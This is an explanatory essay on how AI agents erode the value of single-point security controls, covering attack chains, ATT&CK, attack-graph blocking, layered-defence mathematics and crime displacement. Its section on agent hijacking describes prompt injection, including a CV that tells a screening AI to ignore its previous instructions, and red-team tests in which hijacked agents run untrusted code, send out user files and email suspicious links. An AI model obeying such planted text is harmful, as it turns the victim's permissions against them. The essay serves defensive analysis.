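# Why point mitigations weaken when an adversary can direct a general-purpose AI agent

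## What point mitigations are and how an adversary comes to direct an agent

A point mitigation is a security control that acts on one stage, technique or request and leaves other ways to the same goal open. An email filter that removes dangerous attachments is one example. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin listed the three means of delivery that the incident team at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, saw most often from well-resourced intruders between 2004 and 2010: email attachments, websites and USB sticks. Even a perfect filter blocks only the first, so an intruder who can use either of the others still has a way in.

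Attackers have usually needed extra time and resources to switch methods. A group that has spent months writing believable emails may need other tools and other people to get in another way. A general-purpose agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts with tools across many kinds of task, could remove much of that burden, because the system that wrote the emails can also do the other work. If so, point mitigations protect less than they used to, even where each one still works as designed.

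A route is a complete sequence of steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. Substitution is the attacker's switch to another route, technique or AI model when a control makes the first one harder to use. A shared control sits on a step, resource or permission that many or all routes need. If every way of stealing from a company's bank account ends in a transfer, a rule that a second employee must approve each transfer is a shared control, but the attachment filter is not. Whether a control is shared depends on the attacker's goal, since the approval rule does nothing against an intruder who wants the customer records.

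### The attack chain

The best-known argument for stopping an attack at a single point comes from the same Lockheed Martin paper. Hutchins and colleagues divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called the intrusion kill chain, or attack chain in plainer terms. In reconnaissance, the intruder chooses and studies a target. Weaponization combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a program for remote access. Delivery gets the package to the target, exploitation runs it, and installation leaves a backdoor on the machine. In command and control, the backdoor contacts a server that the intruder runs. The last stage is "actions on objectives", which typically means copying data out.

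The intruder has to get through all seven stages, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. They matched controls to stages: a web proxy that filters traffic at delivery, a patch at exploitation, and firewall rules at command and control.

Their evidence is a case from March 2009. On 3 March the company's team caught an email to five people with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A second email came the next day with the same exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruder had sent it through an internet address used for the second email, and the installer and backdoor had not changed. That overlap was enough for the defenders to stop the third email on delivery.

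The intruder here replaced what was probably the hardest part of the attack to produce, but the defence still succeeded because the intruder reused easier parts. That success rests on a premise that Hutchins and colleagues state openly, that an intrusion is economical only if the intruder reuses tools and infrastructure. They also concede that a different backdoor and installer would have got past a defence that looked only at what happens after the exploit runs. Their premise is about what labour cost in about 2010. An attacker who can have every stage rebuilt for each attempt, at little cost, has much less reason to reuse anything.

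Breaking an attack chain at any stage blocks that route, but it stops the attacker only if every other feasible route depends on the same stage.

### ATT&CK and the choice of techniques

Real intrusions do not always follow the chain's stages in order, either. *Adversary Models*, a 2026 course page from Portland State University, lists this as a limit of the chain, which leaves out attackers who go back a stage or work on several at once. The chain also leaves out insiders, who need no delivery stage because they already have access.

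ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) define a tactic as a short-term goal, such as keeping access to a machine, and a technique as a means of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no fixed order, and one intrusion need not include them all, because the attacker's immediate goals change along the way. Infosec Institute's *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework and the Lockheed Martin Cyber Kill Chain Together* similarly describes attackers skipping some tactics and returning to others several times.

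The catalogue gives a rough idea of how much choice an attacker has. Its first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. The October 2026 version for company networks has 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Much of the growth reflects wider scope, because the 2015 version dealt mainly with Windows and later ones added Mac, Linux and cloud systems, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers invent techniques. Still, with an average of about fifteen techniques per tactic, an attacker has many alternatives when a defender blocks one.

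Strom and colleagues tell defenders that it is unrealistic to cover every technique, or even every way of carrying out a single technique. In their example, a defender who records each use of one built-in Windows command for reading network settings will miss an intruder who gets the same details from another. MITRE's *ATT&CK 101* (2018) makes a similar point about web domains, internet addresses and file fingerprints, which adversaries can easily change. Clues of these kinds gave away the third email in March 2009 because that intruder had not bothered to change them.

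MITRE calls the two models complementary, and they are for reconstructing a past intrusion, but they imply different things about how much a single control helps. In the kill chain, blocking one stage ends the attack, whereas in ATT&CK, an attacker who is blocked from using one technique can pursue the same goal with those that remain.

### Point mitigations at the target and at the model

Mail filters and patches are point mitigations at the target. A patch can be close to perfect and still narrow. Adobe patched its PDF flaw on 10 March 2009, between the second email and the third. Hutchins and colleagues do not establish why the intruder switched to PowerPoint for the third email, on 23 March, but a fully patched PDF reader would not have stopped that email.

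AI companies add controls at the model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. In their basic form, these controls act on the request at hand. An attacker can reword the request, ask for a different piece of the work, or take the same request to another model.

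The crudest input filter looks for known bad phrases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on one because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Filters trained on many examples should do better, but an attacker who studies them can adapt too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. An adaptive attacker is one who knows which defence is in place and changes approach to suit it.

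### Why breadth matters

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of "general-purpose" from the EU's AI Act. People can use a general-purpose system in a wide range of applications for which its makers did not specifically design it. A general-purpose agent can also plan and use tools, so it can carry out work as well as describe it.

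Breadth differs from skill at any one task. If a system writes flawless fraudulent emails but can do nothing else, an attacker using it has nothing left to try once the defender blocks email. A system that is only fair at email, but also fair at researching a target, writing code and finding its way around a network, lets the attacker try another route. The attacker still needs an agent that is good enough at every step of that route, and an agent that is fair at everything may fail at the one hard step that all the remaining routes share.

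There is some evidence that attackers find AI useful at every stage of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analyses over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. Its examples cover every stage, from background research on an organisation's staff to finding sensitive documents in a large store of files. Many of these tasks would look ordinary in isolation, which makes them hard to catch with a filter that checks one request at a time. However, these are attempts by many separate groups in more than 20 countries, and they do not show one attacker handing a whole operation to one agent.

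Rodriguez and colleagues see the main risk in what they call cost collapse. Some stages of an attack, such as finding an unknown software flaw, used to take so much time and expertise that only well-funded groups could attempt complex attacks, and AI could make those stages quick and easy. That could also weaken the defence Lockheed Martin used in the 2009 case, which depended on intruders lacking the resources to redo these stages from scratch for each attempt.

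Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI then mostly added speed and scale. Both the result and the model are now old. The October 2026 update of ATT&CK includes a campaign in which intruders breached Mexican government infrastructure with AI assistance. ATT&CK needed the update because the established frameworks were not designed with AI-using attackers in mind, as Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa had pointed out in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (2025).

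### Misuse by the user and agent hijacking

An adversary can come to direct an agent in two ways, and they put different people in a position to stop it.

In misuse by the user, the adversary instructs the agent directly, through an account with an AI company or on a copy of the model that the adversary runs. The agent has the adversary's own permissions, so it can use their accounts, computers and money, and any access they gain along the way. If an AI company hosts the model, it can filter requests, watch the account and close it, and train the model to refuse. The company can do none of this to a copy that has already been downloaded. The copy keeps any refusal training it had, but the adversary can try to train it away. In either case, the target never sees the instructions and can only defend its own systems.

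In agent hijacking, the adversary directs someone else's agent by planting instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. Planted text that an agent wrongly treats as instructions is called a prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI system to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the system complies, the candidate has directed it without having access to it.

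The trick works because current agents, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, looks similar but can be properly fixed, because programmers can tell the database which part is command and which part is data. David C argues that a language model has no such division inside it. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so there may never be a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them.

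A hijacked agent therefore works with the victim's permissions. CAISI added three kinds of harmful task to a standard set of hijacking tests: running a program from an untrusted source on the user's computer, sending out the user's files in bulk, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. It frequently got the agent to do all three. The adversary needed no account on the user's systems because the agent already had access, so checking logins does not help much. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer writing in the Korean outlet iNews24, observes that an attacker can exploit accounts and permissions that a company properly gave its AI, so the company must also check whether it has allowed the agent's current task.

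The organisation that deploys the agent has the most control over this. It decides which tools to connect, and whether the agent may use its permissions for any purpose (engineers call this ambient authority) or only for the task in hand. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The developer of the model can make it harder to fool. Account bans are useful against a malicious user, but here a ban would fall on the victim.

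The range of things the agent can do also differs between the two cases. A malicious user can use all of the model's abilities and attach any tools they like. A hijacker can use only what the victim has connected, which may be a calendar or the payment system. The victim can limit this range in advance, but nobody can do so for an agent running on the adversary's own machine.

Existing classifications do not quite make this distinction. Ee and colleagues separate attacks on AI models from attacks that use them, but hijacking is both, because the adversary first attacks a model and then uses it to attack. In a Federal Register (2026) notice, CAISI asked for information on risks specific to AI agents. It listed hostile or poisoned data, deliberate backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with, but not owners who give their agents harmful orders.

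An adversary who steals an employee's login and types orders to the company's agent is a borderline case. The adversary misuses the agent as a user would, but the company controls the agent's permissions and could have limited them. A victim's AI can also be just one part of an attack. After thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the company blamed an engineer's hacked laptop and a weakness in its system for approving transactions. A security expert said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the company's own AI tools had also become part of the attack.

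## Mathematical models of alternative routes and layered defences

Blocking a route sets an attacker back only by as much as the next best route is worse. Researchers calculate this difference by modelling the routes as a network and working out what the attacker would do after each possible block. Other models cover layered defences, where the attacker has to get past every layer. Their results are more encouraging for defenders but depend on assumptions that often fail.

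### Attack graphs and the blocking problem

An attack graph maps the positions an attacker can hold and the moves between them. Much of the research concerns Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large organisations use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Each node is a user account, a computer or a group of accounts. An edge from A to B means that an attacker who controls A can use an existing permission or a known flaw to get control of B. The attacker starts at an ordinary account, perhaps one whose owner fell for a fraudulent email, and tries to reach Domain Admin, the account with the most power over the network. A route is any chain of edges from a starting account to Domain Admin.

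Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, model defence as a two-move game. The defender first removes a limited number of edges, for instance by revoking permissions, but cannot remove those the organisation needs. The attacker, who starts from a random account, sees which edges are gone and takes the shortest remaining route. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, let the attacker choose the starting account and give each edge its own failure rate, so the attacker takes the remaining route most likely to succeed. The limit on removals represents staff time. If an administrator needs an hour to check and remove one permission, and the company sets aside one eight-hour day, the limit is eight edges.

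Finding the best edges to remove is hard in general. The 2022 paper proves that its version of the problem is NP-hard even when every attack route is short, so no known method solves all cases quickly as networks grow. The 2021 paper proves that its version is "W[1]-hard" in the budget, even with short routes. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, this rules out a method whose running time grows steeply only with the budget and modestly with the size of the network, so the choice can be hard even for a defender who can remove only a few edges.

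These are worst cases, though. Active Directory networks tend to follow the organisation chart, so their graphs look like trees with a few extra links. Guo and colleagues used that shape to find the best ten edges to remove from a simulated network of 12,001 nodes in 0.03 seconds. For networks like this, computing time is less of a problem than the temptation to use an obvious shortcut.

### Why greedy blocking fails

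The shortcut is to remove the single edge whose loss hurts the attacker most, then repeat until the budget runs out. Computer scientists call this a greedy method, and a security team that works down a ranked list of problems does something similar. On a perfect tree, where each node has only one way up, the greedy method gives the best possible answer.

The greedy method goes wrong when an attacker can use one edge in place of another. In an example from Guo and colleagues, three starting accounts lead to the same middle node, from which two equally short paths lead to Domain Admin. The defender can remove two edges. The greedy method never cuts either onward path, because cutting only one leaves the attacker the other. Instead, it disconnects two of the three starting accounts, and an attacker who starts from the third can still get through. If each of the three steps has a 95% chance of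 success, the attacker's average chance of reaching Domain Admin is about 29%. Cutting both onward paths would reduce it to zero.

The 2021 experiments compared greedy blocking with the best blocking on a larger, simulated network of 5,997 nodes, with ten removals and five starting accounts. The attacker's average chance of reaching Domain Admin was 48.3% under greedy blocking and 30.8% under the best blocking. Deleting four nodes left a network very close to a tree, and the greedy method then found the best answer in all ten trials. Adding duplicate steps to that network gave the attacker two ways to make some moves, and the greedy method missed the best answer in four of ten trials. The attacker's average chance was then 56.6% under greedy blocking and 46.5% under the best blocking.

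A larger budget doesn't necessarily help when edges are removed greedily. On the network of 12,001 nodes, the 2022 study put the attacker's chance of success at 37.6% after five greedy removals and 37.3% after the best five. Ten greedy removals left it at 37.6%, while the best ten reduced it to 11.7%. A team counting revoked permissions would have recorded twice as much work, with no added protection. Greedy blocking does better when the budget is large and few edges can be removed. In one of the 2021 tests with those conditions, it ended up cutting the substitutes too and slightly beat a neural network built for the task.

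Unpredictable defences also help. Guo and colleagues modelled a defender who blocks edges at random. The attacker knows the odds but not which edges are actually blocked. With an average of ten blocks on the same network, the attacker's chance of success fell to about 2%. Random blocking probably suits monitoring better than permissions, since a company can hardly switch its employees' access on and off. It also relies on the attacker committing to one route. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) models moves that can succeed, fail or lead to detection. Detection ends the attack, but after an undetected failure, the attacker can try another route. An agent that can carry out many routes benefits more from being able to try again.

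All the networks in these experiments are simulated, because organisations keep their real ones secret. Ngo (2026), in the thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, explains that real networks can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges, and that they change daily, so a plan based on one snapshot goes out of date. Cutting every route is sometimes impossible, because the organisation needs some of the edges or can't remove enough of them. Ngo cites a finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to the most protected accounts. In one of the methods Ngo proposes, an administrator sees a complete route and picks an edge on it that can be removed, then repeats this until no route is left. With enough time and enough removable edges, this closes every route on the defender's map, but it can't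 close a route that depends on a flaw the defender hasn't found. An agent that is good at finding flaws gives the attacker edges that aren't on that map.

### Three routes and two attackers

An example with invented numbers shows why the attacker's breadth matters. Suppose three routes lead to the same goal. A specialist, who is good at one kind of attack, would need 10, 30 and 60 hours of work for the three routes. A generalist, who is good at every kind, would need 4, 5 and 6. Each attacker takes the route still open that needs the fewest hours.

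| Defender's action | Specialist's cost | Generalist's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Block the cheapest route | 30 (up 20) | 5 (up 1) |
| Block the two cheapest routes | 60 (up 50) | 6 (up 2) |
| Add 10 to a step that all routes share | 20 (up 10) | 14 (up 10) |

Blocking the quickest route adds 20 hours for the specialist but only one for the generalist. The shared control adds 10 hours for both because neither can avoid it, so blocking the route is the better choice only against the specialist. The block works perfectly in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the gap between each attacker's best and second-best routes. If the goal were worth 12 hours of effort, blocking one route would deter the specialist but not the generalist, while the shared control would deter both.

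The example assumes that the extra step takes both attackers the same amount of time. If the step is a form to fill in or a puzzle to solve, an agent might do in minutes what takes a person ten hours, and the shared control would also lose most of its value. The defender also has to know which steps the routes share, which bottleneck analysis is meant to identify.

Changes that look like ordinary upgrades can add routes for an attacker. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) studies attack graphs for computer systems that control physical equipment. It distinguishes components added in series, such as an encryption device that the attacker must also defeat, from components added in parallel, such as a new user account that gives the attacker another way through. The attacker in the model picks the path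 with the highest expected damage, so extra spending helps only if it reduces the expected damage on that path.

### Layers that must all be passed

In the model Oruganti and colleagues use, the chances of success multiply along a path. Two safeguards in series that each let through one attack in ten would together let through one in a hundred. Security engineers call stacking safeguards "defence in depth".

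Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks whether such stacks could withstand AI agents that attack in very large numbers, each in its own way. The basic formula comes from an earlier paper, Lohn (2019), *Defense in Depth*:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each of n layers fails to stop an attempt with probability p, the attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ and is stopped with probability 1 − pⁿ. All N attempts are stopped with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one gets through is L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. This formula assumes that the layers are independent of one another and that the attempts are too.

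When L is small, N is roughly L/pⁿ, so each extra layer lets the defender face 1/p times as many attempts at the same risk. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, six more layers offset a millionfold increase in attempts. Lohn's main result is that a modest number of extra independent layers can offset an exponential increase in attacks.

Whether the number of extra layers is modest depends on p, the chance that each layer fails. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time leave a 0.1% risk that one of five attempts gets through. To keep the same risk against five million attempts, the defender needs 27 layers. Seventeen more security products is a lot to buy and run, and Lohn acknowledges that each one may slow people down. Increases in p also compound across layers. If better agents raise p from 5% to 10% at each of 15 layers, a single attempt becomes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000,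 times more likely to succeed.

The number of attacks can overstate the number of independent attempts. Lohn points out that today's mass attacks, such as self-copying malware, usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy does the same thing. AI agents could vary their approach, but copies of one agent probably share tendencies and blind spots, so a million of them may amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts.

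In another of Lohn's models, each layer only delays the attacker while the defender looks for signs of a break-in. The chance of getting past n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate of detection and τ is the time each layer takes to overcome. If λτ is 1 and there are 20 layers, about one attack in 485 million gets through. If attackers then become twice as fast and defenders don't, about one in 22,000 does. If both sides speed up equally, the odds stay the same, although faster attackers can also make more attacks.

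### Attackers who learn

So far, an attacker who fails has had to start again from the first layer. Lohn also considers attackers who remember, so a layer they have broken stays broken for them and they can concentrate on the next. They fail on average (1 − p)/p times per layer, or n(1 − p)/p times in all.

With 15 layers that each fail 5% of the time, an attacker who must beat all of them in the same attempt needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. An attacker who learns fails only 285 times on average before getting through. For this attacker, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than exponentially.

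Layers can still protect against such an attacker, because every failed attempt risks detection. Lohn assumes that the defender repairs all the layers after catching someone. The worked example has 15 layers, p = 5%, a 95% chance (u) that each attempt goes unnoticed, and 100,000 attackers. One attacker's chance of staying unnoticed through 285 failures is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. Across 100,000 attackers, the risk of at least one breach is 4.4%, consistent with Lohn's "less than 5%".

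But that calculation puts the average number of failures into the exponent, and the average is misleading here. Some attackers get lucky and break through after far fewer than 285 failures, and they are the ones most likely to go unnoticed. It is safer to work through one layer at a time. At each attempt the attacker breaks the layer with probability p, fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)u and tries again, or fails and gets caught. The chance of breaking the layer before getting caught is

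p / (1 − (1 − p)u) = 0.05 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.513

so each layer is close to a coin toss. The chance of winning 15 of these in a row is about one in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, the defender should expect four or five breaches, and the risk of at least one is about 99%. Even if successful attempts can also give the attacker away, the risk is 87%.

Lohn's broader result still holds after the correction, since each extra layer roughly halves an attacker's chances. However, the defender now needs 22 layers to bring the risk below 5%, and doubling the layers becomes the most effective of the three improvements Lohn compares. Lohn finds that doubling any of the number of layers, the detection rate or the number of attempts needed to break each layer would cut the risk to about 10⁻⁸. Calculated layer by layer, the risk is about 0.02% after doubling the layers and about 1% after doubling either of the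 others. Lohn's 2026 workshop version keeps the original figures.

It is generous to assume that the defender has a chance to detect every attempt, because an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software makes most of the mistakes where the defender can't see them. If the defender has a 0.5% chance of noticing each failure instead of 5%, a single attacker gets through all 15 layers about one time in four. Detecting an attempt may also not be enough to stop the attack if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts and the defender can't link the requests.

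Lohn's model assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminal groups, but one adversary running thousands of agents has good reason to pool their results. Closing one agent's account would then do little unless the defender also fixed what that agent had broken.

### Layers with a way round them

Lohn defines p as the chance that a layer fails or is irrelevant. The word "irrelevant" covers substitution, where the attacker switches to another route. If that route avoids a layer, p is 1 for that layer, and it should not count towards n, the number of layers on the route.

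Suppose, again for illustration, that a company has ten independent layers of defence on its main route and that each misses one attempt in ten. A thousand attempts have about a one in ten million chance of producing a breach. Now suppose a second route, through a supplier's account, has only two such layers. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts there succeeds is above 99.99%. A specialist who knows only the main route would still have about a one in ten million chance. Adding an eleventh layer to the main route would make no difference to an attacker who can use the supplier's account.

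### Layers that fail together

Even on a single route, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single safeguard.

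Lohn's 2019 paper models partial dependence between layers. It multiplies pⁿ, the chance that n independent layers all fail, by fⁿ⁻¹, where f is above 1 if one layer's failure makes the next more likely to fail. With p = 0.1 and f = 5, the first layer fails one time in ten and each later one fails half the time, given that the earlier ones have failed. Ten layers then let through about one attempt in 5,000, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent, but each new layer still halves the risk. Extra layers keep helping as long as fp is below 1.

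A flaw common to all the layers is a different matter. It might be an administrator's account that can switch every one of them off. Let c be the chance that an attempt exploits such a flaw. The chance of getting through is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. With p = 10% and c = 0.1%, three layers let through 0.2% of attempts, while ten or even a hundred layers let through about 0.1%. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw, a thousand attempts carry at least a 63% risk of a breach, however many layers there are. Reducing that minimum requires a lower c, which means either removing the flaw or adding a layer that doesn't share it.

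Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can cancel the benefit of backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that a raised potential for such failures is often a substantial part of the risk from a plant deficiency. The standard measure is the beta factor, the share of one component's failures in which a common cause also disables the others. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, all the layers fail together at least 1% of the time, however many there are.

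Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%. By Yang's measure, the pair was worth about 1.3 independent layers. Pairing judges from different companies helped little.

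Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same input. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With ρ = 0 this is simple multiplication. Yang's two judges correspond to a ρ of about 0.43.

Mixing different kinds of safeguard worked better. When Yang combined one of the judges with a list of 174 fixed rules that check the text of an action, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. The result doesn't prove independence, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set they weren't written for. Yang also added a pack of extra rules, which cut the rule list's miss rate by a fifth when the list was measured alone but caught nothing that a set of three judges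 had let through.

Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed, by contrast, tested seven safeguards around a single AI model with attacks that adapt to the defence. They could not show that any pair failed independently, although much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Where the data allowed a comparison, multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates underestimated how often the full set failed.

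## What human offenders do when one route is closed

The attackers in these models always take the best route still open, but criminologists have found over decades of research that real offenders often do not.

Criminologists call substitution "displacement". *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, lists five things an offender can change: the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Displacement is "benign" if the new crime does less harm, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" if it does more. Sometimes crime instead falls even where the new measure doesn't apply, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, a project against burglary in shops might also reduce shoplifting.

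### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender's character or background. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had some information on displacement or diffusion. Many of these looked for it in several ways, which gave 574 checks in all. Two reviewers assessed each check independently, and the evidence was "consistent with" displacement in 26% of checks and with diffusion in 27%.

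The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by kind:

| What could change | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The Center concludes that displacement and diffusion are equally likely, but this holds only when the checks on place are included. In the other four kinds of check combined, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. An intruder who swaps one hacking technique for another is changing method, which only 49 checks covered.

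These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to give a confident answer. They could also miss displacement because offenders may move to another police district or switch to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. This comparison needs figures for the protected area, the streets around it and a similar area elsewhere that shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose burglaries fall by 100 in the protected area, rise by 50 in the surrounding streets and stay the same in the similar area. The net reduction is 50, because the other 50 burglaries moved. Guerette and Bowers found that when crime moved to nearby places, the increase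 there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

Later reviews agree. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of police work concentrated on small areas. In the 16 evaluations with usable data, nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. Braga and colleagues' 2012 review of hot-spot policing found a small but statistically significant benefit to nearby areas. The reviews share some of the same studies, though, so they are not fully independent. They also mostly measure whether crime moves to the next few streets, which is weak evidence about attackers who change method.

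### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings followed. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler wanted to know whether terrorists had turned to something else. Enders explained their reasoning in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Terrorist groups, like businesses, try to economise on limited resources, so if one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they should switch to similar kinds.

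Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of attacks of each kind shifted when each of six policies took effect. Their model, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, so it can pick up cases where a fall in one kind goes with a rise in another.

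*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations, kidnappings and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. The detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, which looks more like a diffusion of benefits, in which a control reduces attacks it wasn't aimed at.

A fall in the total number of attacks can hide malign displacement, a shift to more harmful attacks. In an article by NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attackers who target people instead of protected buildings may cause fewer recorded incidents but more human suffering.

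Reviewers have been more confident about the fall in hijackings than about the rise in other attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, accepts that detectors reduce hijackings but says only that there "may" be a shift to other attacks. The same review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. Enders and Sandler could not observe the same years without metal detectors, so other events of the early 1970s could explain part of what they found.

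Even so, the study is closer to AI-assisted attacks than most research on street crime, because it concerns organised groups with a lasting goal and several ways to pursue it. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones aimed at the terrorists themselves. A metal detector makes one kind of attack harder, whereas a group that loses its money and weapons has fewer resources for attacks of any kind.

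### Chip cards and payment fraud

In the mid-2000s, British shops switched to chip and PIN, in which customers pay by inserting a card and typing a code. A card's chip is harder to copy than its magnetic stripe, so the switch protected payments in person. It did not protect remote purchases (online, by phone or by post), where a thief needs only the card's details.

The 2004 and 2008 figures below come from APACS, then the UK payments industry's body, as published by Electronic Payments International. The 2016 and 2025 figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. All are losses in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

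| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 109.8 |

Displacement was partial at first. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), remote fraud rose by £20.4 million between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. APACS believed that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. But remote fraud was already growing in 2004, and The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005) quotes APACS as saying that the increase that year matched the growth in businesses taking remote payments. Some of the later rise would therefore probably have happened without chips.

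By 2008 total card fraud was above its 2004 level, although it had fallen from 0.14% to 0.12% of the money spent on cards. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* notes that chip and PIN did not protect against the two main types of fraud, remote purchases and fraud abroad. Counterfeit fraud had risen since 2004 because criminals could still use copied stripes in countries without chip cards. That route closed as those countries adopted chips, and by 2025 counterfeit losses were 97% below their 2008 level. The chip was a point mitigation while copied cards still worked abroad, but it came close to a shared control against counterfeiters once most of the world's card terminals required it.

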